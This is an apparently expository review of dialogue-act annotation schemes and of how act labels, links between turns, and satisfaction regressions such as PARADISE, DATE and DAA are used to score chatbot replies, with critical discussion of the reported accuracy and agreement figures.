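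It also depends on the classifier labelling the user's turn correctly. "Dance" on its own looks like an order, and the Switchboard label for an order is action-directive. If the classifier chose that label and the rules converted it to "request", the user's turn would match the chatbot's reply to a request, and the chatbot's mistake would go undetected. Any automatic labeller carries this risk, because a classifier is likely to mislabel some of the same turns that a chatbot misreads.

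The mismatch in the example can be found without labels defined by context. An annotator using the ISO scheme, which was not designed for interviews, could label the user's turn Answer and the chatbot's reply Decline Request, and would find the same mismatch. Another of Han and colleagues' examples better shows what context adds. A user responds to an interview question with "5", and the chatbot accepts it with an acknowledgement. Their scheme labels "5" as gibberish, though it would be a sensible answer to "How many brothers do you have?" An ordinary scheme would label it an answer or a statement, so the chatbot's acknowledgement would look fine.

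### What 91% accuracy shows

Han and colleagues trained the forest on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 with 123 million parameters, to predict the same ratings.

| | Random forest with acts | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 90.6% |
| Precision, inappropriate replies | 0.789 | 0.810 |
| Recall, inappropriate replies | 0.819 | 0.781 |
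| F1, inappropriate replies | 0.804 | 0.795 |
| F1, neutral replies | 0.943 | 0.936 |
| F1, appropriate replies | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| Training time | 11.6 seconds | 1 hour 52 minutes |

For every 100 inappropriate replies, the random forest found 82 and wrongly flagged 22 appropriate ones, while RoBERTa found 78 and wrongly flagged 18. The test set, a fifth of the data, has about 1,800 replies, so the difference in accuracy is about seven replies. Another random split could easily reverse that difference, and Han and colleagues claim only that the two models perform comparably.

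Both programs did well. The paper does not report how common each rating was, but the precision and recall figures fit a test set in which about 56% of the replies were neutral, 23% appropriate and 21% inappropriate. A program that rated every reply neutral would be right a little more than half the time. If the whole collection had similar proportions, a kappa of 0.795 means the two researchers agreed on about 88% of replies before they discussed their differences. Neither program had much room to do better, so this is a poor test of which approach is stronger.

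The forest trains impressively fast, but it can rate a reply in a new transcript only after a neural network has labelled the user's turns. Han and colleagues do not say that their timings include this labelling.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody has measured how much the new labels contribute to the 91% result. The paper doesn't compare them with plain Switchboard labels, or with no act labels. The chatbots have stock phrases, such as an apology for not recognising the user's input, and a forest could learn from the words alone that people rarely rate such a phrase as appropriate. Training the same forest on words only, on words with Switchboard labels, and on words with the new labels would show how much each set of labels helped.

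The features also include what happened after the reply. If the user's next turn is a complaint such as "You didn't listen", it is easy to tell that something went wrong. Using later turns is legitimate when a designer is reviewing old transcripts, but the program may depend on users having reacted, and it could not be used in the same form to stop a bad reply before the chatbot sends it. The paper does not say which turns RoBERTa received. If RoBERTa had only the reply, or only the turns up to it, the forest had an advantage unrelated to dialogue acts.

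Two of the five researchers, Michelle Zhou and Wenxi Chen, worked for Juji, whose chatbots supplied all the data. That gave the team access to thousands of real conversations, which few academics have, but it also means the scheme has not been tested on anyone else's chatbot. Han and colleagues call its performance in other domains uncertain. Outside interest appears limited, as a university's record of the paper shows only four citations in Scopus, a large index of research.

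They also describe their framework as the first to use dialogue acts to evaluate and explain inappropriate replies. But DATE had used act labels to assess dialogue systems in 2001, and Khatri and colleagues' annotators considered context when labelling chatbot conversations in 2018. The narrower claim that these are the first context-aware dialogue acts for interview chatbots is more plausible.

### Does "relevant" already contain the verdict?

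An annotator who labels a reply a "relevant response" has already made most of the judgment that it is appropriate. Suppose one annotator gives 50 replies this label and then rates 48 of them appropriate. A program that rates all 50 as appropriate will match the annotator's rating for 96% of them. But the annotator did the difficult part by judging relevance, and someone would have to do it again for every new transcript. The objection is that labels such as "relevant response" are already ratings, so their success at predicting ratings is circular.

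The circularity objection applies to some of Han and colleagues' labels more than others. Two chatbot acts require the reply to be relevant and empathetic, and another two, "repeat" and the default fallback message, require the chatbot to have failed to understand the user. Assigning any of these four labels already involves much of the judgment about how well the chatbot did. Labeling the users' acts involves less of that judgment, because a user can give a relevant answer and get a dreadful reply. Labeling an act "handling a request" involves none. The paper's best-known example, "dance", is not circular, because neither act is a fault by itself and the fault appears only when someone compares them.

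The classifier and the rules labelled most user turns, so nobody judged whether those turns were relevant. Human judgment is therefore less likely to have influenced the users' labels. But "relevant answer" may no longer mean what it did to the expert who defined it, since the rules may not be able to detect relevance. The simplest way to avoid circularity is to leave relevance out of the labels and rate it separately, as the judges in *Socio-Emotional Response Generation* do.

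A label that implies a reply was inappropriate can still be useful if it accurately identifies the kind of fault. A designer who learns only that two replies were inappropriate doesn't yet know what to fix. If one was a fallback message after a relevant answer, the chatbot needs to recognise more answers, whereas if the other acknowledged gibberish, the chatbot needs to be stricter about what it accepts.

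Some evidence suggests that designers want this. In *Designing Effective Interview Chatbots* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), five students with no experience of chatbot design each built an interview chatbot and described the help they would have liked. Almost all wanted a measure of how well their chatbot was doing, and almost all expected that they still wouldn't know how to improve it. The researchers then built a tool that computed performance measures from transcripts and suggested changes. In a trial with ten chatbots and 1,349 users, the chatbots designed with the tool interviewed significantly better and gave users a significantly better experience.

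The 2021 tool gave designers scores, suggestions and sample conversations together, so its success can't be credited to act labels. The 2023 program has not been tested with designers, though its creators list this as future work. A fair trial would give some designers only the flagged replies and others the flagged replies with their act labels, then compare how many replies each group repaired. Circularity would not affect the result, because the trial would measure improvement in the chatbot rather than agreement with someone's ratings.

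### Speech functions

A label can refer to other turns without judging how good a reply is. The linguists Suzanne Eggins and Diana Slade developed such a scheme for casual conversation, with 45 labels called speech functions. In 2023, Lidiia Ostyakova and colleagues reduced it to 32 labels and had three experts with linguistics degrees apply them to 64 everyday dialogues containing 1,030 utterances. *A Fully Automated Pipeline for Conversational Discourse Annotation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2025) describes how the labels work.

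Each speech function is a path from the general to the specific. Suppose someone says "I'm moving to Leeds" and a friend asks "When?" The friend's question is React.Rejoinder.Support.Track.Clarify, which has five parts:

- React: the speaker is responding to something, here the other person's remark.
- Rejoinder: the response develops the topic.
- Support: it is supportive of the other speaker.
- Track: it is a question.
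- Clarify: its purpose is to get more information about the current topic.

If the friend had opened the conversation with a request for a fact, the label would have been Open.Demand.Fact. Most schemes would label both utterances as questions, and the annotator would have to work out from the transcript whether they followed from anything earlier. The third main branch, Sustain, covers speakers who continue from their own previous remark. Its most common label, for added information, accounts for 21.8% of the utterances, and questions like "When?" account for 12%.

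None of the five parts of the label for "When?" implies that it was a good question. The friend might have been told the date a minute earlier. A few speech functions come closer to judgments of quality. One of them, Resolve, is for responses that supply the information a question requested, so "I like sports" cannot be a Resolve after "What do you eat?" An evaluator could look for questions that never receive a Resolve. This requirement is still narrower than "relevant and empathetic", so it leaves less room for the annotator's general opinion of the reply.

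The detail makes the labels harder to apply. Crowd workers who chose labels by answering a series of yes/no questions had a macro F1 of 0.46 against the experts. Some of the difficulty comes from overlap between categories. When Petukhova and Kochmar had a language model sort the labels into a tree of questions, one branch was for positive or negative responses to a previous statement and another was for providing requested information. "No, it closes at five" fits both, and GPT-4o made many of its mistakes in following the tree when choosing between them. *Redefining annotation practices leveraging large language models for discourse annotation* also uses speech functions, and describes such labelling as highly subjective and often hampered by ambiguous class descriptions.

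### Did they answer the question?

The context-based label that chatbot evaluators most want is whether a reply answers the question. The best evidence on how far readers agree about this label comes from research on politicians. For *Did they answer?* (2021), Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues collected 1,000 questions and responses from 20 US congressional hearings. Annotators decided whether the witness had answered, had shifted to a different question or given only part of an answer, or had said that they could not answer. They then labelled the intent, such as whether a shift was an attempt to correct the question or to dodge it.

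Annotators disagreed about the combined label for 53.5% of the responses. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.652 for the act but 0.376 for the intent. They most often disagreed about whether a response was a direct answer or a dodge. In one case, a witness responded to a question about emails with "We have never said we would not provide those." One annotator took this as a factual answer and another as an evasion.

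How annotators felt about a witness was only weakly related to the intent they chose, which suggests that political sympathies explain little of their disagreement. On some responses, all the annotators agreed. When asked whether he had spoken to a company's chief executive immediately, one witness began, "We shut down the app. We demanded—". All six annotators called this a dodge, including the two who viewed him favourably.

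These results bear on the circularity objection. They support labelling the act separately from any judgement of motive, since people agree much better on the act. They also show that even careful readers with the question in front of them can disagree about whether it was answered. Agreement might be higher on ordinary chatbot conversations, because a chatbot usually has less reason to be evasive than a witness does.

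Ferracane and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which labels annotators had given. Adding the question to the input lowered macro F1 slightly, from 57.6% to 56.4%, even though every act in the scheme depends on the question. Adding the annotators' feelings about the witness raised it to 60.5%. The researchers suspect that the classifier needed the question in another form. The responses themselves also contained strong clues. Direct answers often included "yes", and witnesses who couldn't answer tended to use "I" and "not".

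A classifier can assign a label defined by context without using the context much. An evaluator can check for this by pairing replies with questions from other conversations. If the classifier still labels most of these replies as relevant answers, it isn't comparing the reply with the question.

*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer scheme, for a competition to detect evasive answers in interviews with US presidents. The scheme has nine labels for how a president responded and three verdicts on how clear the response was. Each label leads to exactly one verdict, according to *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026).

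| Verdict | Labels |
|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit answer |
| Ambivalent | Implicit answer, answer that is too general, partial answer, dodging, deflection |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer, claiming ignorance, asking for clarification |

A lookup table can convert each correct label into its verdict without error, so predicting the verdict from the label would be pointless. The nine labels are useful because they add detail to the verdict. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) defines dodging as ignoring the question entirely, and deflection as starting on the subject and then moving to a different point. An interviewer might repeat the question after a dodge, but after a deflection it would be better to say which part is still unanswered.

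Annotators don't always agree on the nine labels. According to *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), the competition counts a prediction as correct if it matches any annotator's label. This is a reasonable way to treat an ambiguous answer, but it produces higher scores than comparing against a single label would. When three annotators choose three different labels, a program guessing at random among the nine is right a third of the time instead of a ninth.

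The labels can be used in more settings than the verdicts. *PolERo* (2026) applies the same scheme to Romanian politics, after a linguist adapted the definitions and settled the borderline cases. An evaluator could also apply the nine labels to a chatbot, but would have to reconsider the verdicts in the table. A president who asks for clarification has given a clear non-reply, but a library's chatbot is right to ask "Which branch?" when a visitor asks about Sunday opening hours, even though that question gets the same label.

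## Can the link to earlier talk be recorded separately from the label?

A link annotation points from a reply to the utterance it responds to, so the label itself can stay general. For example, if a visitor asks about Sunday opening and the chatbot replies "Which branch?", the annotator labels the reply as a question and links it to the visitor's question. If a later answer also links to the visitor's question, the chatbot did eventually deal with it. The annotator can record this without deciding whether the chatbot's replies were any good.

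### Two kinds of link in the ISO standard

A functional dependence links a response, such as an answer, to the act it responds to. A feedback dependence links a remark about hearing or understanding to the talk it concerns. Bunt notes that "OK" and "Really?" concern a whole dialogue act, while "Tuesday?" concerns a single word. Annotators also use feedback dependence when one speaker corrects or completes another's words.

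This invented exchange between a traveller and a chatbot contains both kinds.

| Turn | Speaker | Words | Function | Functional dependence | Feedback dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traveller | "When is the first bus to the airport on Saturday?" | Set Question | – | – |
| 2 | Chatbot | "Saturday?" | Check Question | – | Turn 1 |
| 3 | Traveller | "Yes." | Confirm | Turn 2 | – |
| 4 | Chatbot | "5.40." | Answer | Turn 1 | – |
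| 5 | Traveller | "OK." | Positive feedback | – | Turn 4 |

The answer in turn 4 is linked to the question, with two other turns in between. Bunt advises against also giving turn 3 a feedback dependence, even though it is about whether the chatbot heard correctly, because anyone who answers a question implicitly shows that they understood it.

An answer can also depend on two earlier acts. In one of Bunt's examples, a traveller asks about trains from Harwich to York, the system asks which day, and the traveller says "Tomorrow morning." The list of trains that follows links to both the original question and the added detail, because together they make up the question it answers.

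The main limitation is that many acts have neither kind of dependence. "Which branch?" has none, because a question is not by nature a response, and a statement that changes the subject has none either. Evaluators therefore can't use a missing link to tell a sensible request for clarification from a reply that ignores the user.

### Numbered pairs in meetings

Links matter more when several people are talking, because a reply often doesn't come straight after the utterance it responds to. *The ICSI Meeting Recorder Dialog Act (MRDA) Corpus*, by Shriberg, Dhillon and colleagues, describes labels for 75 real meetings at the International Computer Science Institute, with about six speakers in each. Annotators gave every utterance an act label from an adapted Switchboard scheme and marked adjacency pairs separately with numbers and letters.

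In one meeting, a researcher says that you can't just print out some values and look at them, and another replies, "not unless you had a lot of time". The annotators coded the first remark 34a and the second 34b. The shared number marks them as a pair, and the letters show which came first. Neither remark is a question, so the coding covers more than questions and answers.

An utterance can belong to two pairs. Later in the same meeting, someone wonders whether the system would do better if they could train it for a particular measure of error, and a colleague objects, "well you actually are." The annotators coded this objection 37b.38a because it responds to the earlier remark (37b) and opens a new pair (38a). Four short utterances from other turns come between the remark and the objection, so a program that paired each utterance with the one before would have linked the objection to the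 wrong utterance.

### Positions instead of pointers

The Conversation Analysis Modelling Schema also combines acts with adjacency pairs, but it records only an utterance's position in a pair, not which pair it belongs to. In *Inter-annotator Agreement Using the Conversation Analysis Modelling Schema, for Dialogue*, Duran, Battle and Smith (2022) took 27 act labels from the ISO standard and added 11 position labels. Each utterance gets one label of each kind.

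The base pair carries out the main purpose of an exchange. Other pairs can come before it, after it, or between its two parts. Suppose someone asks for directions to the zoo, and the other person asks, "Are you driving or walking?" The request opens the base pair, and the question about travel opens an inserted pair. The answer, "Walking", completes the inserted pair, and the directions then complete the base pair. Three other labels cover single utterances that don't need a partner, such as a closing "Thanks".

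These labels show that the question about driving is a step towards an answer, which is what an evaluator needs to know about "Which branch?" But they work less well when two base pairs are open at once. If a user asks two questions in a row and the chatbot answers one, the labels show that the reply completes a base pair but not which one.

### Labels attached to the links

In *Dependency Dialogue Acts*, Cai, King and colleagues (2023) attach labels to the links between units of talk. Every unit links to at least one earlier unit or, if it starts a new thread of conversation, to itself. Annotators can give a unit several links and a link several labels. The labels include 31 dialogue acts, mostly from Switchboard, and relations such as cause and contrast.

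Under this scheme, "Which branch?" links to the visitor's question, while an unprompted change of subject links only to itself. A program can also use the links to separate overlapping conversations. In one classroom transcript, some students prepare to discuss a worksheet about pulleys while others check that their recording equipment is on properly, and the links divide the talk into those two threads.

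The same researchers later published a collection of conversations labelled in this way. *In Search of the Lost Arch* (Cai, King and colleagues, 2025) describes the 33 conversations, which have just over 9,000 units and come from physics and engineering classes, a board game played in person and another played online. In the physics class, a student asks what the mechanical advantage of a pulley is. Several classmates say 2, and one says "I said 4". One link marks that reply as an answer to the question, and a second marks its contrast with a classmate's answer.

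### Do people agree on the links?

Two trained annotators labelled each of the 33 conversations independently, then resolved their disagreements. Duran and colleagues tested their scheme on 15 first-year linguistics students, who had studied adjacency pairs for five weeks but had no training in the scheme. Three students labelled each set of conversations. Both studies used forms of Krippendorff's alpha that count near misses as partial agreement.

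| Scheme | Labels | Links or positions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting corpus (kappa, six broad classes) | 0.80 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Conversation Analysis Modelling Schema (alpha) | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Dependency Dialogue Acts (alpha) | 0.53 to 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.39 to 0.49 |

The ranges in the last row depend on how finely the researchers divided the labels. Agreement was higher with broader categories.

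The students agreed much less on positions than on acts. Many confused the first and second parts of pairs, whose labels differed by one letter. They also disagreed about where the main business began. When a restaurant-booking system said "hello what can i help you with today", six students treated this as the start of the base pair and the other nine treated it as part of the greetings. Either reading is reasonable, because the utterance is both a greeting and a question.

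Duran and colleagues also report a measure called beta, which estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own labelling habits. Beta is much higher than alpha, at 0.74 for acts and 0.60 for positions. They attribute the gap to differences in those habits, but their separate tests found the habits mostly similar. The gap also grows with the number of annotators. It almost disappears in their examples with two annotators, but on a practice conversation that all 15 students labelled, alpha for positions is 0.37 and beta is above 0.95. An error in the calculation seems a more likely explanation than different habits, so alpha is the safer measure.

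In the Dependency Dialogue Acts corpus, by contrast, annotators agreed more on links than on labels. Training probably helped, and the task may also have been easier because annotators only had to decide what an utterance responds to, not which part of the exchange is the main one.

But the comparison probably favours links, because the measure identifies each one by the positions of the two units it connects. Two annotators who linked every unit to the one before it, without reading either, would get a perfect alpha of 1. The preceding unit is often a good guess, since links in the spoken conversations reach back only about 1.3 to 1.5 units on average.

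Another comparison in the same paper shows almost no difference between links and labels. The annotators' original links had an F1 of 0.88 to 0.90 against the final version they settled on, and their original labels had an F1 of 0.86 to 0.90. These figures may be a little high because the annotators' own work contributed to the final version, but they provide no evidence that trained people find links harder than labels.

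Agreement on links and labels together was lower, at below 0.5. This figure is more relevant for someone counting answers to particular questions, because the count is wrong if the annotator links an answer to the wrong question or doesn't label it as an answer.

### What an evaluator can count

In the invented conversation below, a camper asks a campsite's chatbot five questions and gets five replies. An annotator has labelled each reply as an answer and recorded which question it responds to.

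| Turn | Speaker | Words | Act | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camper | "Is there a shop on the site?" | Question | – |
| 2 | Camper | "And can I bring my dog?" | Question | – |
| 3 | Chatbot | "Yes, on a lead." | Answer | Turn 2 |
| 4 | Camper | "What does a pitch cost in June?" | Question | – |
| 5 | Chatbot | "Yes, the shop opens at eight." | Answer | Turn 1 |
| 6 | Chatbot | "A pitch is £30 a night." | Answer | Turn 4 |
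| 7 | Camper | "Are the showers heated?" | Question | – |
| 8 | Chatbot | "Dogs must stay on a lead." | Answer | Turn 2 |
| 9 | Camper | "Can I pay by card?" | Question | – |
| 10 | Chatbot | "You can pay when you arrive." | Answer | Turn 9 |

Without the links, five questions and five answers look like a perfect record. With them, a simple program can find three problems:

- The question about the showers never gets an answer, because no link points to turn 7.
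- The answer about the shop is late. It comes four turns after the question, when the camper has already moved on to the price.
- Turn 8 responds to the wrong turn. It points to the question about the dog, which already had an answer, while the question about the showers was waiting.

The program needs exceptions for useful delays and for questions that no longer need an answer. In the exchange about the airport bus, the answer comes three turns after the question, but the turns in between check what the traveller said. In an example from Bunt, someone asks the time, explains that they have a train to catch, and then sees that it's already too late.

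Neither links nor labels show whether an answer is true. If the price in June is actually £36, turn 6 is false, but its label and link are still correct.

Turn 10 is harder to classify. The chatbot was evidently responding to the question about cards, but the camper still doesn't know whether the campsite accepts them. If an annotator links the reply as an answer, the record hides that failure. The annotator can avoid this by not calling it an answer, but that requires judging that the reply doesn't supply what the camper wanted. A label such as "relevant answer" requires much the same judgement, so recording links separately reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it.

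Rating relevance separately would avoid this problem. The link from turn 10 to turn 9 would then show only that the chatbot was trying to answer, and the rating would show whether it succeeded.

### What the links cost

Labelling the meetings took about three hours for every ten minutes of talk. At that rate, the whole corpus of about 72 hours would take some 1,300 hours. That time included dividing the speech into utterances and labelling the acts, and Shriberg and colleagues don't say how much of it was spent marking pairs.

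Duran and colleagues' students spent an average of 78 seconds on each utterance in the practice conversation, but only 20 seconds in the last conversation. At 20 seconds each, one person could assign both labels to a thousand utterances in about five and a half hours. Because the students agreed so little on positions, a careful project would need more time for training and settling disagreements.

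Based on what they called limited experiments, Cai and colleagues reported in 2023 that annotating with Dependency Dialogue Acts was about as efficient as using the Switchboard labels. After labelling the full corpus, they said the process took a lot of time and was hard to scale up because it needed trained annotators. Language models might eventually reduce this work, although GPT-4o was less accurate than people at finding links in the 2025 tests. An evaluator interested only in ignored questions could also save time by recording only the links from replies to users' questions.

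It is less clear whether this effort is worthwhile, because none of these studies tests whether links help predict how people rate a chatbot's replies. The closest evidence is Duran's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Conversation Analysis for Computational Modelling of Task-oriented Dialogue*, which tested the position labels on conversations with an in-car assistant. Positions predicted the labels of later utterances better than acts did, and they also helped a language model predict the wording of replies. This shows that positions carry information about what usually comes next in a conversation, but not that they help identify good replies.

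Cai and colleagues used their links to map who responds to whom. In one board game, the map showed that the player in the pilot role was driving most of the discussion. A similar map could show whether a classroom assistant was drawing students into a discussion or dominating it, but someone would still have to decide how much the assistant should say.

A direct test would collect people's ratings of chatbot replies and compare how well act labels predict those ratings with and without links. Links would probably add little for a chatbot with one user who waits for each reply, because most would point to the previous turn. They could add more when users send several messages at once or several people share a chat. In the online board game, where players typed to one another, links reached back about 2.5 units on average, roughly twice as far as in the classrooms.

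## How are act labels turned into a quality score?

One way to turn act labels into a quality score is to count the acts in each conversation and work out which counts go with satisfied users. Another is to compare each reply with human conversations and score it highly if people often perform the same act at that point. Counting came first, in 2001, when researchers wanted to compare telephone systems that booked flights.

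### Predicting satisfaction with PARADISE

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) had already proposed a way to combine different measurements of a conversation into one score. It discusses two systems that give train times. The first asks callers to confirm what it heard, for example "Do you want to go to Milano?" The second builds its guess into the next question, and the caller has to object if the guess is wrong. Earlier researchers had found the first system succeeded more often but took about twice as long. They couldn't say which was better overall because they didn't know how much success mattered compared with speed.

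PARADISE gets the answer from users. They fill in a satisfaction survey after each call, and a linear regression finds the weights that best predict their answers:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success, using Cohen's kappa between the details that the caller and system exchanged, such as the departure city, and the details they should have exchanged. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns or the time taken. N converts each measurement into standard deviations above or below its average, so the regression can compare seconds with turns. The regression supplies α and the weights wᵢ.

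Suppose the weights are 0.4 for success and 0.3 for length, with length subtracted. If the first system is one standard deviation above average on both and the second is one below on both, they score 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, so the slower system wins narrowly. With impatient callers, the weights might be swapped, and the faster system would win.

### What DATE counts

In June 2000, a trial of nine travel-planning systems under Communicator, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, produced 662 calls. Walker, Passonneau and Boland (2001), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*, noticed that the standard logs recorded how many turns a system took and how long they lasted, but not whether the system was asking questions, giving information or apologising.

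To fill this gap, Walker and Passonneau (2001), in *DATE*, introduced a scheme whose name stands for Dialogue Act Tagging for Evaluation. It labels the system's utterances in three dimensions:

- The speech act is what the utterance does. There are ten, including requesting information, presenting information, offering and apologising.
- The subtask is the part of the trip that the utterance helps to plan, such as the destination, the date or the price. There are 14.
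- The conversational domain is the task itself, the communication (whether the system heard correctly), or the "situation frame" (how to use the system and what it can do).

These examples come from a call in the trial.

| System's words | Speech act | Subtask | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please say yes or no." | Instruction | – | Situation frame |
| "And, what city are you flying to?" | Request for information | Destination | Task |
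| "Flying from Miami to Minneapolis," | Implicit confirmation | Origin and destination | Communication |
| "Ticket price is 390 dollars." | Presenting information | Price | Task |
| "Great! I am adding this flight to your itinerary." | Acknowledgement | Booking | Task |

With separate dimensions, an evaluator can measure how much of a call was used to settle the date, counting both the system's requests for it and its confirmations. The evaluator can also measure how much was used to check what the caller said, across all subjects.

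Because the systems built their sentences from templates, a program could label every utterance correctly by matching it against a list of patterns. A second program then calculated the share of each call spent in each domain, the total length of the utterances on each subtask, and the number of times certain acts occurred. These figures went into the PARADISE regression alongside the standard measurements.

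### What the 662 calls showed

The best model without act labels explained 37% of the variance in users' satisfaction scores. Adding the DATE figures raised this to 42%. The table leaves out one act measure that was not statistically significant.

| Measure | Weight without acts | Weight with acts |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the assigned trip | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Length of the call | −0.15 | −0.31 |
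| Average length of the system's turns | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Words recognised correctly | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Explicit confirmations | – | 0.11 |
| Talk about the price | – | 0.11 |
| Requests for the date | – | 0.10 |
| Open questions about travel plans | – | 0.09 |
| Questions about the type of trip | – | 0.09 |
| Talk about the booking | – | 0.08 |
| Acknowledging a car rental | – | 0.07 |

All the act measures have positive weights, though callers probably didn't enjoy being asked for the date. Walker and colleagues suggest that many of these acts were landmarks that showed how far a call had got. A system typically asked for the date only after it had understood both cities. Someone who never communicated a destination would be less satisfied than someone who got most of the way to a booking.

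The weight for call length fits this explanation. It doubled when the acts were added to the model, perhaps because a long call can mean either progress or trouble. Once the model includes other evidence of progress, extra time is a clearer sign of trouble.

If the landmark explanation is right, a designer can't use these weights as instructions, because a system that asked for the date twice as often would not make its callers happier.

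The gain from 37% to 42% is also weaker evidence than it looks. Walker and colleagues measured it on the same calls they used to set the weights, and adding predictors to a regression never worsens its fit to those data. They had more than twenty act measures to choose from, so some could have improved the fit by chance. They acknowledged that the models still needed testing on unseen calls.

### The automatic version, and the acts that predicted dissatisfaction

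Hastie, Prasad and Walker (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation*, tested the idea on 1,242 calls made to eight travel systems in 2001. They trained a regression tree (a decision tree that predicts a score) on 994 of the calls and tested it on the other 248. The tree predicted the sum of five survey answers, including how easy the task was and whether the user would use the system regularly.

Three act patterns lowered the predicted satisfaction:

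- The system apologised for not understanding the caller.
- It asked for the date more than once. Either it had misunderstood the first answer or the trip had several legs, and callers were generally less satisfied with complicated trips.
- It asked its opening question about travel plans more than once, which meant that the call had gone wrong and started again.

Date requests therefore counted in a system's favour in the 2000 data and against it in the 2001 data. These results needn't conflict, because the first date request in a dialogue may be a sign of progress and the second a sign of failure. A linear formula has to give every date request the same weight, but a tree can treat the second one differently.

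The two studies also differ on confirmations. In the linear model, explicit confirmations ("You will depart on September 1st. Is that correct?") counted more toward predicted satisfaction than implicit ones, while the tree predicted higher satisfaction for long calls with several implicit ones. Hastie and colleagues suggest that the systems had become more natural between the two studies. It's hard to tell whether that explains the difference, because the calls, systems and statistical methods also differed.

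The tree's predictions correlated with users' scores at 0.614, compared with 0.595 without DATE labels. The labels therefore added about two percentage points of explained variance, less than half the gain in the earlier study. With only 248 test calls, such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

For the 0.614 correlation, people judged whether each call succeeded, so the method was not fully automatic, despite the paper's title. When a program made that judgement instead, the correlation fell to 0.484, or 0.459 without the DATE counts.

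The second comparison understates what the acts contributed, because the program used DATE labels to judge success, for example by looking for an acknowledgement of a flight booking. It distinguished calls that failed, calls that booked a flight, and calls that also arranged a car or hotel with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common outcome. Judging success may have been the most useful application of the labels, since it saved someone from checking every call.

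The patterns that had covered every utterance in 2000 covered only 60% of what the system said a year later, because the developers had changed the system's wording. Hastie and colleagues had to label another 800 patterns by hand. A chatbot that composes a new sentence each time has no such list of patterns to label.

### Do the weights work elsewhere?

A PARADISE model reflects the users and systems whose data it was trained on. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), a model trained on novices' calls could not predict the scores of experienced users. Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006) argue in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* that researchers had paid too little attention to how they chose predictors and how normalisation affected prediction accuracy.

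Predicting one caller's survey answers about a single call is harder still. *Comparing Regression Methods for Dialogue System Evaluation on a Richly Annotated Corpus* (Georgila, 2022) uses a version of the 2001 calls that labels the callers' acts as well as the systems'. Georgila trained models on 500 calls and predicted each of the five survey answers for another 506. Linear regression, the method in PARADISE, achieved correlations between 0.14 and 0.35. More flexible methods did better, reaching about 0.5 for how easy the task was, but only 0.27 for whether users knew what they could say.

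Georgila's figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.614, because a single survey answer is noisier than the sum of five. Her models also counted acts without separating them by type, so an apology counted the same as a booking. Her results do show that the amount of talk is a fairly weak predictor of how an individual felt.

Researchers still use PARADISE. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, had programmers ask an AI coding assistant whether health-records software met privacy requirements. They labelled the turns and narrowed 21 possible predictors of satisfaction to three. Satisfaction was lower when the assistant's replies were long and when more turns were labelled "given data", and higher when the assistant took the initiative.

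They interpret the second result as a dislike of information-dumping, but users may just have disliked long conversations, which is a simpler explanation. The number of "given data" turns correlated with the total number of turns at 0.98, so the two were almost the same measurement. The finding about initiative could depend heavily on one conversation, which contained a third of all the turns with that label. With only 32 conversations in the regression, the weights could look quite different in another sample.

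Task success was not among the three remaining predictors. Participants mostly agreed with the assistant's assessments, many of which were wrong. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues therefore warn developers against training an assistant to maximise the predicted score, because this might only make wrong answers more convincing. The same caution applies to any score whose weights come from satisfaction, since people can be satisfied with a false answer.

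### Scoring each transition

A designer can't tell from a whole call's score which reply to fix. *Spoken Dialogue Evaluation for the Bell Labs Communicator System* (2002) criticizes dialogue-level measures for this reason and describes a study in which people rated the system's replies turn by turn. Han and colleagues later automated this kind of rating with a random forest, but someone first had to rate thousands of replies to train it.

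*Automatic Evaluate Dialogue Appropriateness by Using Dialogue Act* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses human conversations, rather than ratings, as its standard. Its method, Dialogue Act Appropriateness (DAA), assumes that people usually respond to each other with suitable acts, so a chatbot's reply is more likely to be appropriate if people often use the same act to answer that kind of utterance.

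The method has three steps:

1. A classifier trained on Switchboard labels every utterance in a large collection of human conversations.
2. A program counts which acts follow which when the speaker changes. It uses the last utterance of one turn and the first utterance of the next.
3. The same classifier labels the chatbot's conversations, and each reply's score is the probability of its act given the user's act:

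DAAᵢ = P(act of reply i | act of the user's preceding utterance)

If 60% of human replies to yes/no questions begin with a plain statement, a chatbot that responds to such a question with a plain statement scores 0.6. The score for a conversation with N replies is the geometric mean of the reply scores, which is the Nth root of their product:

DAA = (DAA₁ × DAA₂ × … × DAA_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a library's chatbot gives three replies, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.02. Their product is 0.006, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is 0.18. The ordinary average is 0.37. If the third reply had scored 0.4, the geometric mean would have been 0.49, so one unusual reply cuts the conversation's score by almost two-thirds.

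That may be fair if the third reply was nonsense, but it might have been "Which branch?", a sensible response to a question about Sunday opening hours. If people seldom answer such a question with another question, the reply gets 0.02 and sharply lowers the score. The effect is smaller in a longer conversation. Nine replies at 0.5 and one at 0.02 give a score of 0.36. But a transition that never occurs in the human conversations has a probability of zero, which makes the score for the whole conversation zero regardless of length, unless the evaluator adjusts for this.

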